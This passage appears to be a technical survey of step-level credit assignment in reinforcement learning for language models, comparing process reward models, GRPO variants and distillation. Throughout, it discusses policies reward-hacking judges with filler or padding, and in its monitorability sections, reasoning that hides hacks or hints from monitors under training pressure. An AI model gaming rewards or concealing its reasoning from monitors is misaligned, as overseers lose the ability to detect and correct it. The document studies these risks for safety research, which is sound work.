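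Suppose 99% of a model's answers are ordinary, with a true quality of 0.5 that the judge estimates correctly on average. The other 1% are filler with a true quality of 0, which the judge scores at 0.95. At first, the judge overrates answers by less than 0.01 on average. Filler usually outscores the ordinary answers in its group, so training makes it more common. Once half the answers are filler, the average score has risen from about 0.50 to 0.73, while the average true quality has fallen to 0.25. The same judge, unchanged, now overrates answers by 0.48 on average.

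A judge can be less reliable on harder questions even if the policy does not exploit it. Liu and colleagues find that many reward models can perform worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) compared PRM scores with the correctness of final answers. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on 500 competition problems, but much less well on olympiad-level problems and on DAPO-MATH, a hard training set, where many correct solutions got low scores. This may be partly because the team multiplied the step scores, which lowers the overall scores of long solutions.

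Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers would reduce the drift, but it requires new labels. With eight sampled continuations per step, labelling one batch of 1,024 ten-step answers would take about 82,000 continuations. Liu and colleagues also note that judges take resources to train, run and maintain, particularly PRMs and generative judges. PRIME avoids step labels by updating its judge from answer checks alone, but it has to train a second model alongside the policy.

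In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify the same two problems, reward hacking under a fixed PRM and the cost of dense labels. Their method combines PRM scores with feedback on the whole answer and uses an attention mechanism to emphasise critical steps. It reached 36.7% on AIME24 with 11,000 training samples at a training cost of only $38, but that score does not show how well the method resists reward hacking over a long run.

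Scoring answers with a second judge can at least reveal the drift. Agrawal and colleagues trained one policy directly on the Qwen PRM's scores, then scored its answers with both that PRM and Math-Shepherd's. The answers averaged 0.508 on the Qwen PRM but 0.033 on Math-Shepherd's. Answers from a policy trained with their own method, VeriGate, averaged 0.201 and 0.142, respectively. Both policies got under 2% of the final answers right, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. Two PRMs can still make the same mistakes, which comparing their scores would not reveal.

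### How often answer checks give no signal

A policy can exploit a reliable answer check far less easily than a PRM, so several methods let the check decide when the judge's scores count. They differ in what they do when the check gives every answer in a group the same reward. If each of $G$ answers is correct with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, that is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 66% when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95.

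Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, analyzed a GRPO run on competition mathematics with groups of eight and found that 58.77% of 16,882 training steps had groups with equal rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. In the 7-billion-parameter GRPO run in *PAPO*, the share of answers with zero advantage rose more steeply, from about 40% to 69%.

These figures combine groups whose answers are all correct with groups whose answers are all wrong. Agrawal and colleagues counted only the questions on which every sampled answer was wrong, before and after one pass of GRPO through the data.

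| Model | Training problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

All-wrong groups therefore become slightly rarer as a model improves, while all-correct groups become more common. The three methods below use the judge in different places:

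| Group | VeriGate | Posterior-GRPO | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Judge only | No signal about quality | No signal |
| Mixed | Answer check only | Answer check, then judge among correct answers | Answer check, plus judge among correct answers |
| All correct | No signal | Judge only | Judge only |

Yu and colleagues' EP-GRPO has no separate judge for the policy to learn to please. It measures how much more likely each token has become than under the starting model, and uses the answer check to set whether training encourages or discourages that change. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 30.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 27.1% for GRPO. As with SPRO, though, the token signal measures how far training has moved the model, not whether a step is right.

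### VeriGate uses step scores when every answer fails

VeriGate applies ordinary GRPO to mixed groups and turns to the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. If answer $i$ has $S_i$ steps with PRM scores $r_{i,j}$, each token of step $j$ then gets the advantage

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

where $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of these sums over all the steps in the group.

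Suppose a group has two failed answers, one with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the other with 0.9 and 0.2. The sums of the scores from each step onward are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first answer, and 1.1 and 0.2 for the second. The advantages are about +1.57, +0.13 and −1.15 for the first answer, and +0.45 and −0.99 for the second. Training encourages the good openings and discourages the low-scoring endings, so the policy learns from a group that GRPO cannot use.

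However, summing the scores rewards padding again. If the second answer opened with three extra harmless steps that scored 0.9 each, those steps would get advantages of about +1.82, +1.08 and +0.33, and the advantage of the first answer's opening step would drop from +1.57 to +0.17. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all the sums for a question, or multiplying them by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The proof does not cover padding, which changes one answer's sums more than another's. It also does not cover a trick that adds 0.1 to every step score, because that raises the sums most for steps with many others after them.

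The gate limits how much training can reward such tricks. The table shows its effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, with the paper's results averaged over six benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checks with GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer checks with Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, all questions | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, all-wrong groups only | 26.7% |
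| VeriGate's step advantages, all questions | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate raised the average by 16.7 points when the reward was the product of the PRM scores, and by 6.1 points with VeriGate's step advantages. With the gate, step-level credit averaged only about one point higher than a single PRM score per answer. Most of the benefit therefore came from restricting the PRM with the gate rather than from step-level credit.

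The paper's reported gains of about 20% and 12% for the two model sizes are averages of relative improvements. VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 percentage points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the 7-billion-parameter one. For example, the larger model's rise from 6.67% to 10.00% on AIME24 is a 50% relative improvement, but only one more problem solved out of 30.

VeriGate also relies on the PRM for questions the model cannot solve, where the PRM is likely to be least accurate. These made up about 40–46% of questions on MATH and would make up about four in five on DAPO-MATH, so the answer check would have little effect there. The main experiments did not use training data that hard.

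### Posterior-GRPO rewards reasoning only when the result passes

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, use the judge only on successful answers. Their method trains models to write programs, and its reward is

$$R = R^f + R^o + R^o R^t$$

$R^f$ rewards the required format, $R^o$ is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and $R^t$ is a reward model's score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1. When $R^o$ is 0, the reasoning score adds nothing to the reward. That score is for the reasoning as a whole, so every token of an answer still gets the same advantage.

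Among answers that follow the format, a failed program never gets a higher reward than one that passes. Suppose two of four programs pass, with reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Leaving out the format reward, the rewards are 1.9, 1.3, 0 and 0, which give advantages of about +1.33, +0.60, −0.97 and −0.97. If all four pass with reasoning scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, whereas GRPO with test results alone would give all four an advantage of 0.

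To train the reward model, Fan and colleagues had a language model rewrite pieces of reasoning into better and worse versions that differed in factual accuracy, logical rigour and coherence. The reward model learned to score the better version higher. Across four families of programming benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training with test results alone and 57.4% after training with Posterior-GRPO.

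A later version of the work, called ReCode, compared this strict gate with two looser rules over 500 updates. The first counted the reasoning score for failed programs too, and the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 updates while programming performance stagnated. The second weighted the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, and it also did worse than the strict gate. With the strict gate, the reasoning score rose slowly and programming performance improved alongside it.

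The same reward model also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. On one of them, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy was 83.0% with and without the reward model. The gain came from the other two, including AIME24, where the model solved two more problems.

### PAPO compares the quality of correct answers

PAPO also limits the judge to correct answers, but it gives the judge more influence in mixed groups. A 20-billion-parameter model reads the problem, a reference solution and the answer, and applies a written rubric. The whole answer gets 1 if it is fully correct, 0.5 if it is generally correct with small errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. PAPO adds the rubric scores, standardised among the correct answers, to the usual GRPO advantage:

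$$A_i = A^{\text{out}}_i + A^{\text{proc}}_i$$

The second term is zero for wrong answers, and for a correct answer that is the only one in its group.

Suppose three of four answers are correct, and those three have rubric scores of 1, 1 and 0.5. The final-answer advantages are +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for the wrong one. Adding the rubric advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 brings the correct answers to +1.28, +1.28 and −0.84. Training therefore discourages the third answer, which is correct but has a minor gap in its reasoning. Under Posterior-GRPO, the same scores would give all three correct answers positive advantages.

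PAPO raised accuracy on olympiad-level problems by 3.3 to 6.1 points across five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, each trained with three random seeds. On the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO's accuracy peaked and then fell to 43.0%, while PAPO's kept improving and ended 8.3 points higher. PAPO kept the share of answers with zero advantage at about 44%, compared with 69% for GRPO late in training.

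The results depended heavily on how the two signals were combined. Multiplying the rubric score by the final-answer reward and standardising once gave 46.7%, only 0.4 points above GRPO's best result. Standardising the rubric scores over all answers, with wrong answers scored as zero, gave 49.6%, compared with 51.3% for PAPO.

Control runs suggest that PAPO's gains did not come simply from having some signal in groups where all answers are correct. When random scores replaced the rubric scores among correct answers, accuracy ended at 37.4% or 38.5%, below GRPO's. When answer length replaced them, accuracy peaked at 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. A matched run with the real rubric scores ended at 49.7%. Switching to a better judge, a 120-billion-parameter model with a five-level rubric, raised the best result from 51.3% to 54.7%.

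### What gating cannot fix

VeriGate does not address bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. In a mixed group it gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a sound solution, and in an all-correct group it does nothing. Yu and colleagues had a language model check the steps in a GRPO-trained model's answers without telling it whether the final answers were right. It marked 6.6% of the steps in correct answers as wrong, yet GRPO would reinforce all of these wrong steps.

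Posterior-GRPO and PAPO can favour sound solutions over lucky guesses, but they depend entirely on the judge to tell the two apart. Fan and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, and the 7-billion-parameter version picked the sound one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect judge would have limited influence in Posterior-GRPO because, apart from the format reward, a program that passes with worthless reasoning gets a reward of 1 and a program that fails after flawless reasoning gets 0.

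PAPO's judge looks much more accurate. On 332 answers with correct results, its scores matched the majority of three human annotators 94.6% of the time. But those answers came from the model before it was trained on the judge's scores. After training, on problems that both models solved, 47.7% of the PAPO-trained model's answers contained an explicit verification step, compared with 22.7% of the GRPO-trained model's. The added verification may be useful, or it may partly be a style that the judge scores highly. Repeating the human check on the trained model's answers would help distinguish the two.

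Gating also requires a result that can be checked by a program or against a reference answer. Liu and colleagues point out that such answers are unavailable or hard to verify in many domains. An open-ended argument or a piece of advice may have no single correct result, and in that case no gate can stop a policy from exploiting the judge. Checking only some of the problems is sometimes enough. Answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept PURE training from ending in empty replies. But those were the same kind of mathematics problem as the rest of the training data, so the results do not show that checking mathematics answers would stop a model from exploiting the judge in a field where answers can't be checked.

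## Whether trained steps show the reasoning the model used

Even a perfect judge would check only the text of a step, not whether the step helped to produce the answer. Gui and colleagues call a step "faithful" if the required evidence supports it, but researchers who monitor AI systems usually call reasoning faithful if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses the second meaning and distinguishes faithfulness from whether a person can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed. It is clearer to call a step *supported* when the evidence backs it, and reasoning *transparent* when the text describes the computation behind the answer.

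Suppose a model correctly answers 1991 to the earlier question about Freddie Mercury's death.

| How the model arrived at 1991 | What it wrote | Supported | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the date in a document | "The document gives his death as 1991." | Yes | Yes |
| Remembered the date from earlier training | "The document gives his death as 1991." | Yes | No |
| Guessed the most frequent year | "1991 appears most often, so I will guess it." | No | Yes |
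| Guessed the most frequent year | "Queen released an album in 1991, so he died then." | No | No |

### Why step rewards act only on the text

The sentences in the first two rows are identical, so any step judge gives them the same score. Policy-gradient training computes its rewards from sampled text, so the rewards don't favour reading the date over remembering it. Gui and colleagues define a supported step by the knowledge it "uses", but their judge receives only the sentence and the list of required facts. Training can therefore make steps better supported without making the reasoning more transparent.

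It can also make the reasoning less transparent. The honest guess in the third row fails FaithRL's evidence check, so it earns no credit even in a good answer, while the misleading sentence in the second row gets full credit. FaithRL applies this signal to the part of the response set aside for thinking, which is the text a monitor would read.

Credit estimated from sampled continuations comes closer to measuring a step's effect. A decorative sentence leaves the chance of success unchanged, so VinePPO would give it almost no credit. Low credit doesn't prove that a step is decorative, though, because predictable but necessary steps also get very little.

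A model's written reasoning can differ less from its actual computation on hard problems, because the model needs to write down intermediate results to use them. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) observe in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that current models tend to write out all the critical steps when a problem is difficult. FaithRL's answers were only a few steps long, so a model could probably do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

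### What a higher supported-step ratio measures

During FaithRL's training, the measured share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. This measure uses the same definition of support as the reward, and Gui and colleagues do not name a separate checker for it. A model could raise this share in several ways.

Let $s$ be the true share of supported steps, $a$ the share of supported steps that the judge passes, and $b$ the share of unsupported steps that it passes by mistake. The measured ratio is

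$$m = a\,s + b\,(1-s)$$

Training can raise $m$ by raising $s$, or by raising $b$ as the policy finds unsupported sentences that the judge accepts. Suppose $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ starts at 0.05. Then the initial 51.4% means that about 52% of steps were actually supported. If $s$ stayed at that level, the judge would have to pass about 69% of unsupported steps for $m$ to reach 82.5%. That seems unlikely, though a smaller increase in $b$ could explain part of the rise.

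A more plausible explanation is that the model writes fewer planning sentences, which the judge marks as failures. If an answer has five supported facts, four planning sentences and one unsupported claim, its ratio is 50%. Deleting the planning sentences raises it to 83%, almost the same rise as in the experiment, even if the model arrives at its answer exactly as before. A different judge following the same instructions would also give the shorter answer a higher ratio, so replacing the judge would not rule out this explanation.

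The mathematics results are somewhat more independent because mathematics was not in the training data, but the judge's instructions were nearly the same as in training. Those instructions were also inconsistent, specifying 0 or 1 in one place and −1 or 1 in another.

On GSM8K, 68.3% of all steps with FaithRL were both supported and part of a correct answer, compared with 52.3% with GRPO. Gui and colleagues present these figures as support within correct answers and infer that the gains came from better reasoning instead of lucky guesses, but the figures rise whenever accuracy does. Among the steps of correct answers, 79.5% were supported with FaithRL and 72.7% with GRPO. Among the steps of wrong answers, FaithRL's share was lower, at 42.6% against 55.4%. About 2.5 points of FaithRL's 6.6-point lead in the share of all steps that were supported come from having more of its steps in correct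 answers.

### Evidence that does not depend on the judge

One way to test transparency is to change the document or a written step and check whether the answer changes too. For example, a researcher could edit Mercury's year of death in the document to 1989. If the model still answers 1991 and cites the document, the cited evidence did not produce the answer. If the answer changes to 1989, the researcher can then alter the written step and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step, although the model may instead have corrected the altered step without writing the correction down.

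FaithRL's unanswerable questions, which lack a document with a needed fact, are a limited experiment of this kind. A program counts refusals by matching strings, so the step judge plays no part in counting them. Adding the step signal to the new outcome reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's correct refusals by three points, which suggests that its answers came to depend slightly more on the documents. However, filtering had removed from two of the three datasets many of the questions that a model could answer from memory while citing a document as if the answer came from it. The test also cannot show whether the written steps describe how the model used the documents.

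OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) measures how well a second model can detect particular behaviour by reading the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change the input and check whether a monitor can detect the effect on the reasoning.
- Process tests use problems with known solution paths and check which path the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something about the output, such as whether the model cheated on its tests.

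The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a filter that makes the intervention tests less sensitive to noise. Running these tests before and after step-level training would show whether better-supported steps had also become more informative. For a high score, the text only has to reveal the behaviour being monitored, not describe every part of the computation.

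### Tests with planted hints

In the best-known intervention test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. They used six kinds of hint and kept only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Otherwise it gave other reasons for the answer, which a judge of steps might well have accepted when the hinted answer was right.

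Chen, Benton and colleagues also tested whether rewarding correct final answers during training would make the reasoning more transparent. It helped at first, but the acknowledgement rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. This shows that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the reasoning transparent, but it isn't evidence about step rewards, because the training rewarded outcomes.

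Those models are now old. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) ran a similar test on 12 openly available reasoning models and found 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking text in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer shown to the user in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. It acknowledged the hint in both in the remaining 32% or so, which means the thinking text mentioned the hint in roughly 88% of cases. Much of the difference from the earlier 25% and 39% may come from the choice of models and the grading method, and a model can acknowledge a hint without explaining how it affected the answer. Still, the result suggests that thinking text can be much more informative than the final explanation, which is a reason to be careful about training on the thinking text.

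### Monitorability in late 2026

More recent evidence suggests that newer models depend less on their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, studies two abilities that could make reasoning text, or chain of thought, less useful to a monitor. The first, solving problems without writing any reasoning, improves with some architecture changes and as the base model gets better at predicting text. The second, controlling what the reasoning text contains, can increase with reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

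The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 gives one of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

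Models have also gained more control over the text of their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found little of this control in any frontier reasoning model. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to leave the content out, so the test doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's own tests also found Astra less monitorable than earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

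These tests measure general abilities, not step-level rewards, and Astra is far more capable than the small models in most step-level experiments. But the results make it riskier to generalise from those experiments. A small model that has to write out a calculation cannot easily write something else in its place, while a model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics unaided has much more freedom to write steps that a judge will score highly.

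### What laboratories say about rewarding reasoning text

Training that penalises certain content in a model's reasoning can teach the model to omit that content while continuing the behaviour it described. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it said it could not train the reasoning text to comply with policies or user preferences, because it wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning.

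Rewarding the text may also have benefits. OpenAI's later paper *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the training reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents if the optimisation was light. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several laboratories, acknowledges that rewarding the process could make models reason more safely and help supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. It also warns that the text may then reflect the model's decisions less accurately, and calls for more research into the trade-off.

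Training can still affect the reasoning when the reward does not score it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final output, so training the output to look good can change the reasoning too. Developers may also use the reasoning to find and fix reward hacks over several training runs, which favours models whose reasoning does not reveal the hacks.

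*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on the effect of direct pressure on the reasoning text. They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, the share of reward hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the text mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so pressure on the text is the likely cause.

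Kaufmann and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, offer a way to predict which rewards will do this. They ask whether text that earns a high reward can truthfully describe the computation that earns a good result:

| Relation between the two rewards | Example | Expected effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Rewarding sound derivations that lead to correct answers | Improves it |
| Orthogonal | Rewarding reasoning in capital letters | None |
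| In conflict | Penalising any mention of a strategy that the result requires | Reduces it |

The tests used one task in which a model could insert a backdoor into code and another in which it had to keep track of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other two kinds. In the coin task, a length penalty alone caused a conflict, because it pushed the model towards abbreviations that a monitor could not interpret. Methods that shorten reasoning therefore need to be checked for monitorability, even if they never penalise its content.

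Kaufmann and colleagues classify process supervision as aligned with the outcome reward, which fits a PRM that rewards correct calculations the model needs to solve the problem. FaithRL's evidence check is harder to classify because it can encourage transparent reasoning on some questions and discourage it on others. It is aligned when the model needs the documents to find the answer and writes down the facts it takes from them. But when a guess or a shortcut also earns the outcome reward, an honest description of it fails the check, so the two rewards conflict.

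Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise in these experiments, because the models tended to keep writing down what they were doing. This may explain why some earlier training runs left the reasoning readable despite an incentive to hide it, and it fits OpenAI's finding that light optimisation against a monitor can be beneficial. So if the text is still informative after a short run, that is weak evidence that it will be after a longer run with the same reward.

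## How much step-level credit gains in measured comparisons

Step-level credit is usually meant to produce more correct answers from the same amount of training. PURE and VPPO beat training on final answers by about one to five points, and FaithRL roughly halved one model's hallucinations. But differences of a few points can also come from extra sampling, better tuning or luck.

### What a fair comparison needs

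Both methods in a comparison should start from the same model, use the same data and sample the same number of tokens, counting any continuations that a method discards after scoring them. The comparison should also count the judge's computation, since a 70-billion-parameter judge needs about ten times as much arithmetic per token as a 7-billion-parameter policy. Researchers should tune each method with equal effort and train each one several times with different random seeds, because in one of the noise-correction experiments, two runs that should have been equivalent differed by nearly four points.

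An ablation should change only how the method assigns credit. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a control of this kind, which gives each token a random weight between 0 and 1. *d-TreeRPO* (2025) holds the number of answers at 16 per question. Step credit from a tree of answers with shared openings beat giving every token the final reward, whether that baseline used answers from such a tree or sampled them independently. The gap was largest on puzzles. The experiment used a diffusion language model, which does not write strictly from left to right, so ordinary models may behave differently.

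Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment for what they report.

| Condition | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that credits whole trajectories | 40 |
| Same model, data and budget | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| Ablation of the credit-assignment part | 39 |
| Extra cost of credit assignment, in numbers | 21, and 2 more with a rough substitute |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |

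Half of the 42 papers give no measure of uncertainty. Seven repeat only the evaluation, which measures how much a finished model's score varies but not how much results vary between training runs. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeats training, compared with nine of the 27 on agents. The papers are not a random sample, and researchers may have run checks they did not report. The audit does not cover tuning effort.

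Many papers plot accuracy against training updates, which makes it easy to misread how much compute each method used. Suppose GRPO reaches a certain accuracy after 1,000 updates with 512 sampled answers each. A step-level method gets there in 500 updates, but its continuations double the sampling to the equivalent of 1,024 answers per update. Both methods have then sampled the equivalent of 512,000 answers, so the step-level method has saved no sampling, although a plot against updates would show it learning twice as fast. It may still save some computing time if it never trains on the continuations. If GRPO spends half its time sampling and half training, each step-level update takes 1.5 times as long, and 500 of them take three-quarters of GRPO's total time. Running a judge would add to that time.

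### Results at equal compute

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured this trade-off in 1,668 training runs on six small models. Their main step-level method adds VinePPO-style credit to GRPO by cutting each answer at five positions and sampling four continuations from each cut. These continuations made up 91% of all the text. Evenly spaced cuts should give the same share, because the 20 continuations would average half an answer each and together be as long as ten full answers, or ten elevenths of the total.

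The table shows the method's lead over GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in percentage points of accuracy on competition problems. The first three rows are averages over twelve seeds. The last row comes from a separate study with eight seeds and longer answers.

| Basis of comparison | Four continuations per cut | One continuation per cut |
|---|---|---|
| Equal updates | +1.5 | – |
| Equal sampled tokens | −14.9 | −6.8 |
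| Equal GPU time, stopping when the step-level method has used its tokens | −7.8 | −2.2 |
| Equal GPU time, stopping when GRPO has used its tokens | −3.3 | −1.1 |

At equal tokens, GRPO had made 584 updates and the method with four continuations had made 50. The gap is smaller at equal GPU time because generating continuations in large batches takes less GPU time per token than training on them. The last figure in the table, −1.1, is not statistically significant. A version closer to VinePPO also trailed GRPO by 1.1 points in that study, but it trained for less time and was level with GRPO when both were compared at that shorter time.

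Credit assignment that needs no extra sampling did not beat GRPO at equal training time either. Singh and colleagues trained a simple critic to predict success from the model's internal activations. One version scored 0.7 points higher than GRPO at equal tokens, but fitting the critic lengthened training by about a quarter, and at equal training time that version scored 0.7 points lower.

These results are strong evidence against sampling continuations throughout short answers, but they cover little else. The main study capped most answers at 380 tokens, and uniform credit does relatively little harm at that length. The runs were short, none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and the study did not test trained step judges. The original VinePPO experiments also compared the method mainly with PPO, a baseline that needs more computing resources than GRPO.

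In the same study, doubling the learning rate raised GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which is more than VPPO's lead over its closest baseline. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same change lowered accuracy by about three points. Step-level methods may also need different settings from GRPO. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) reports that training with localised credit was stable only at half the learning rate that two related projects had used. A comparison that uses one untuned learning rate for both methods can therefore favour either of them.

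### The case for outcome rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs among the DeepSeek team's unsuccessful attempts. The team found it hard to define a small step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. It also writes that a PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking and takes further resources to retrain. In the team's experiments, the benefits of PRMs did not justify the extra computation during large-scale training. The team adds that its failures do not show that such methods cannot work.

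Part of this verdict is now outdated. Small judges that reason before answering find errors much more accurately than the PRMs of early 2025 did, and answer checks can limit reward hacking. The objection about cost is harder to dismiss because it applies even to a perfect judge.

Deng and colleagues argue that outcome rewards are enough for search agents once training is stable. GRPO with their LLDS penalty, which protects correct answers, averaged 0.441 on a 3-billion-parameter instruction-trained model and 0.483 on a 7-billion-parameter one. Tree-GRPO, the best method with step-level rewards, averaged 0.424 and 0.439. But some of the scores for competing methods come from other papers, and the step-level methods did not have the LLDS penalty. The comparison shows that stabilising GRPO can improve scores more than adding step rewards does, but it did not test whether step rewards would still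 help a stabilised run.

### Where step credit has the stronger case

Long agent runs offer more room for improvement because a single run can contain dozens of decisions. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROVER, which limits compute by evaluating very few of them. It works on tasks where some runs succeed but fewer than half do. A language model compares a successful run with the failed ones and picks up to four consecutive turns that may explain the different outcomes. PROVER then restores the environment just before and just after those turns and samples eight continuations from each point. If the success rate is higher from the later point, those turns receive the increase as extra credit.

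The table shows average success across household tasks, online shopping and search questions, in percent.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as PROVER uses | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| CriticSearch, which uses a judge's verdict on each action as credit | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER with randomly chosen turns | – | 59.7 |
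| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The second row shows that the extra runs don't explain PROVER's lead. In the random control, the gain disappears when the method measures credit in arbitrary places, so measuring credit accurately is not enough on its own. PROVER generated only 2–17% more text than GRPO, and the judge cost 4 to 11 US cents per update. Each update took 10% longer on the household tasks and 62% longer on search, and the control for extra runs does not give GRPO that additional time.

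The averages come from three evaluation runs, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs. With a larger judge from the same model family, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell to 62.4. The drop could be due to the change of judge or to training runs varying by a couple of points.

GiGPO's advantage over GRPO was much smaller in the tests by Jung and colleagues than in its original paper. On the household tasks, the original paper reported a lead of 13 to 14 points, while Jung and colleagues measured leads of 1.7 and 3.2 points. On shopping with the larger model, GiGPO trailed GRPO by 4.8 points. Newer base models may explain much of the difference, because GRPO already solved 84% and 94% of the household tasks, leaving less room for improvement. Teams may also tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own.

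Zhang conjectures that more sampling is the better use of compute for short reasoning, while better credit assignment is worth the extra compute for long agent runs. The two sets of experiments fit that pattern, but they differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

Step credit also has a clear use on questions where none of the model's samples succeed. In the InT experiments, a model solved its hardest problems in about 0.1% of attempts. At that rate it would need nearly 700 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, whereas a judge can score the eight failed answers that already exist. But judges are least accurate on such questions. A fair test would give GRPO extra attempts that use as much compute as the judge does.

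A false step in a model's explanation can mislead a doctor even if the diagnosis is right. When the reasoning itself matters in this way, a step-level method that only matched GRPO's accuracy could still be worth using if it improved the reasoning. To show that it did, researchers would have to measure the reasoning with a check that wasn't used in training.

### What large training runs use

Recent work also uses teacher models as a source of dense credit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek first used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming. The company then trained a single model by on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers, which entirely replaced the previous generation's stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks.

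In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and a teacher supplies probabilities for every token. A common version uses the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities as the token's advantage:

$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{\pi_E(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_E$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. The method therefore provides credit for every token without step boundaries, a PRM or continuations.

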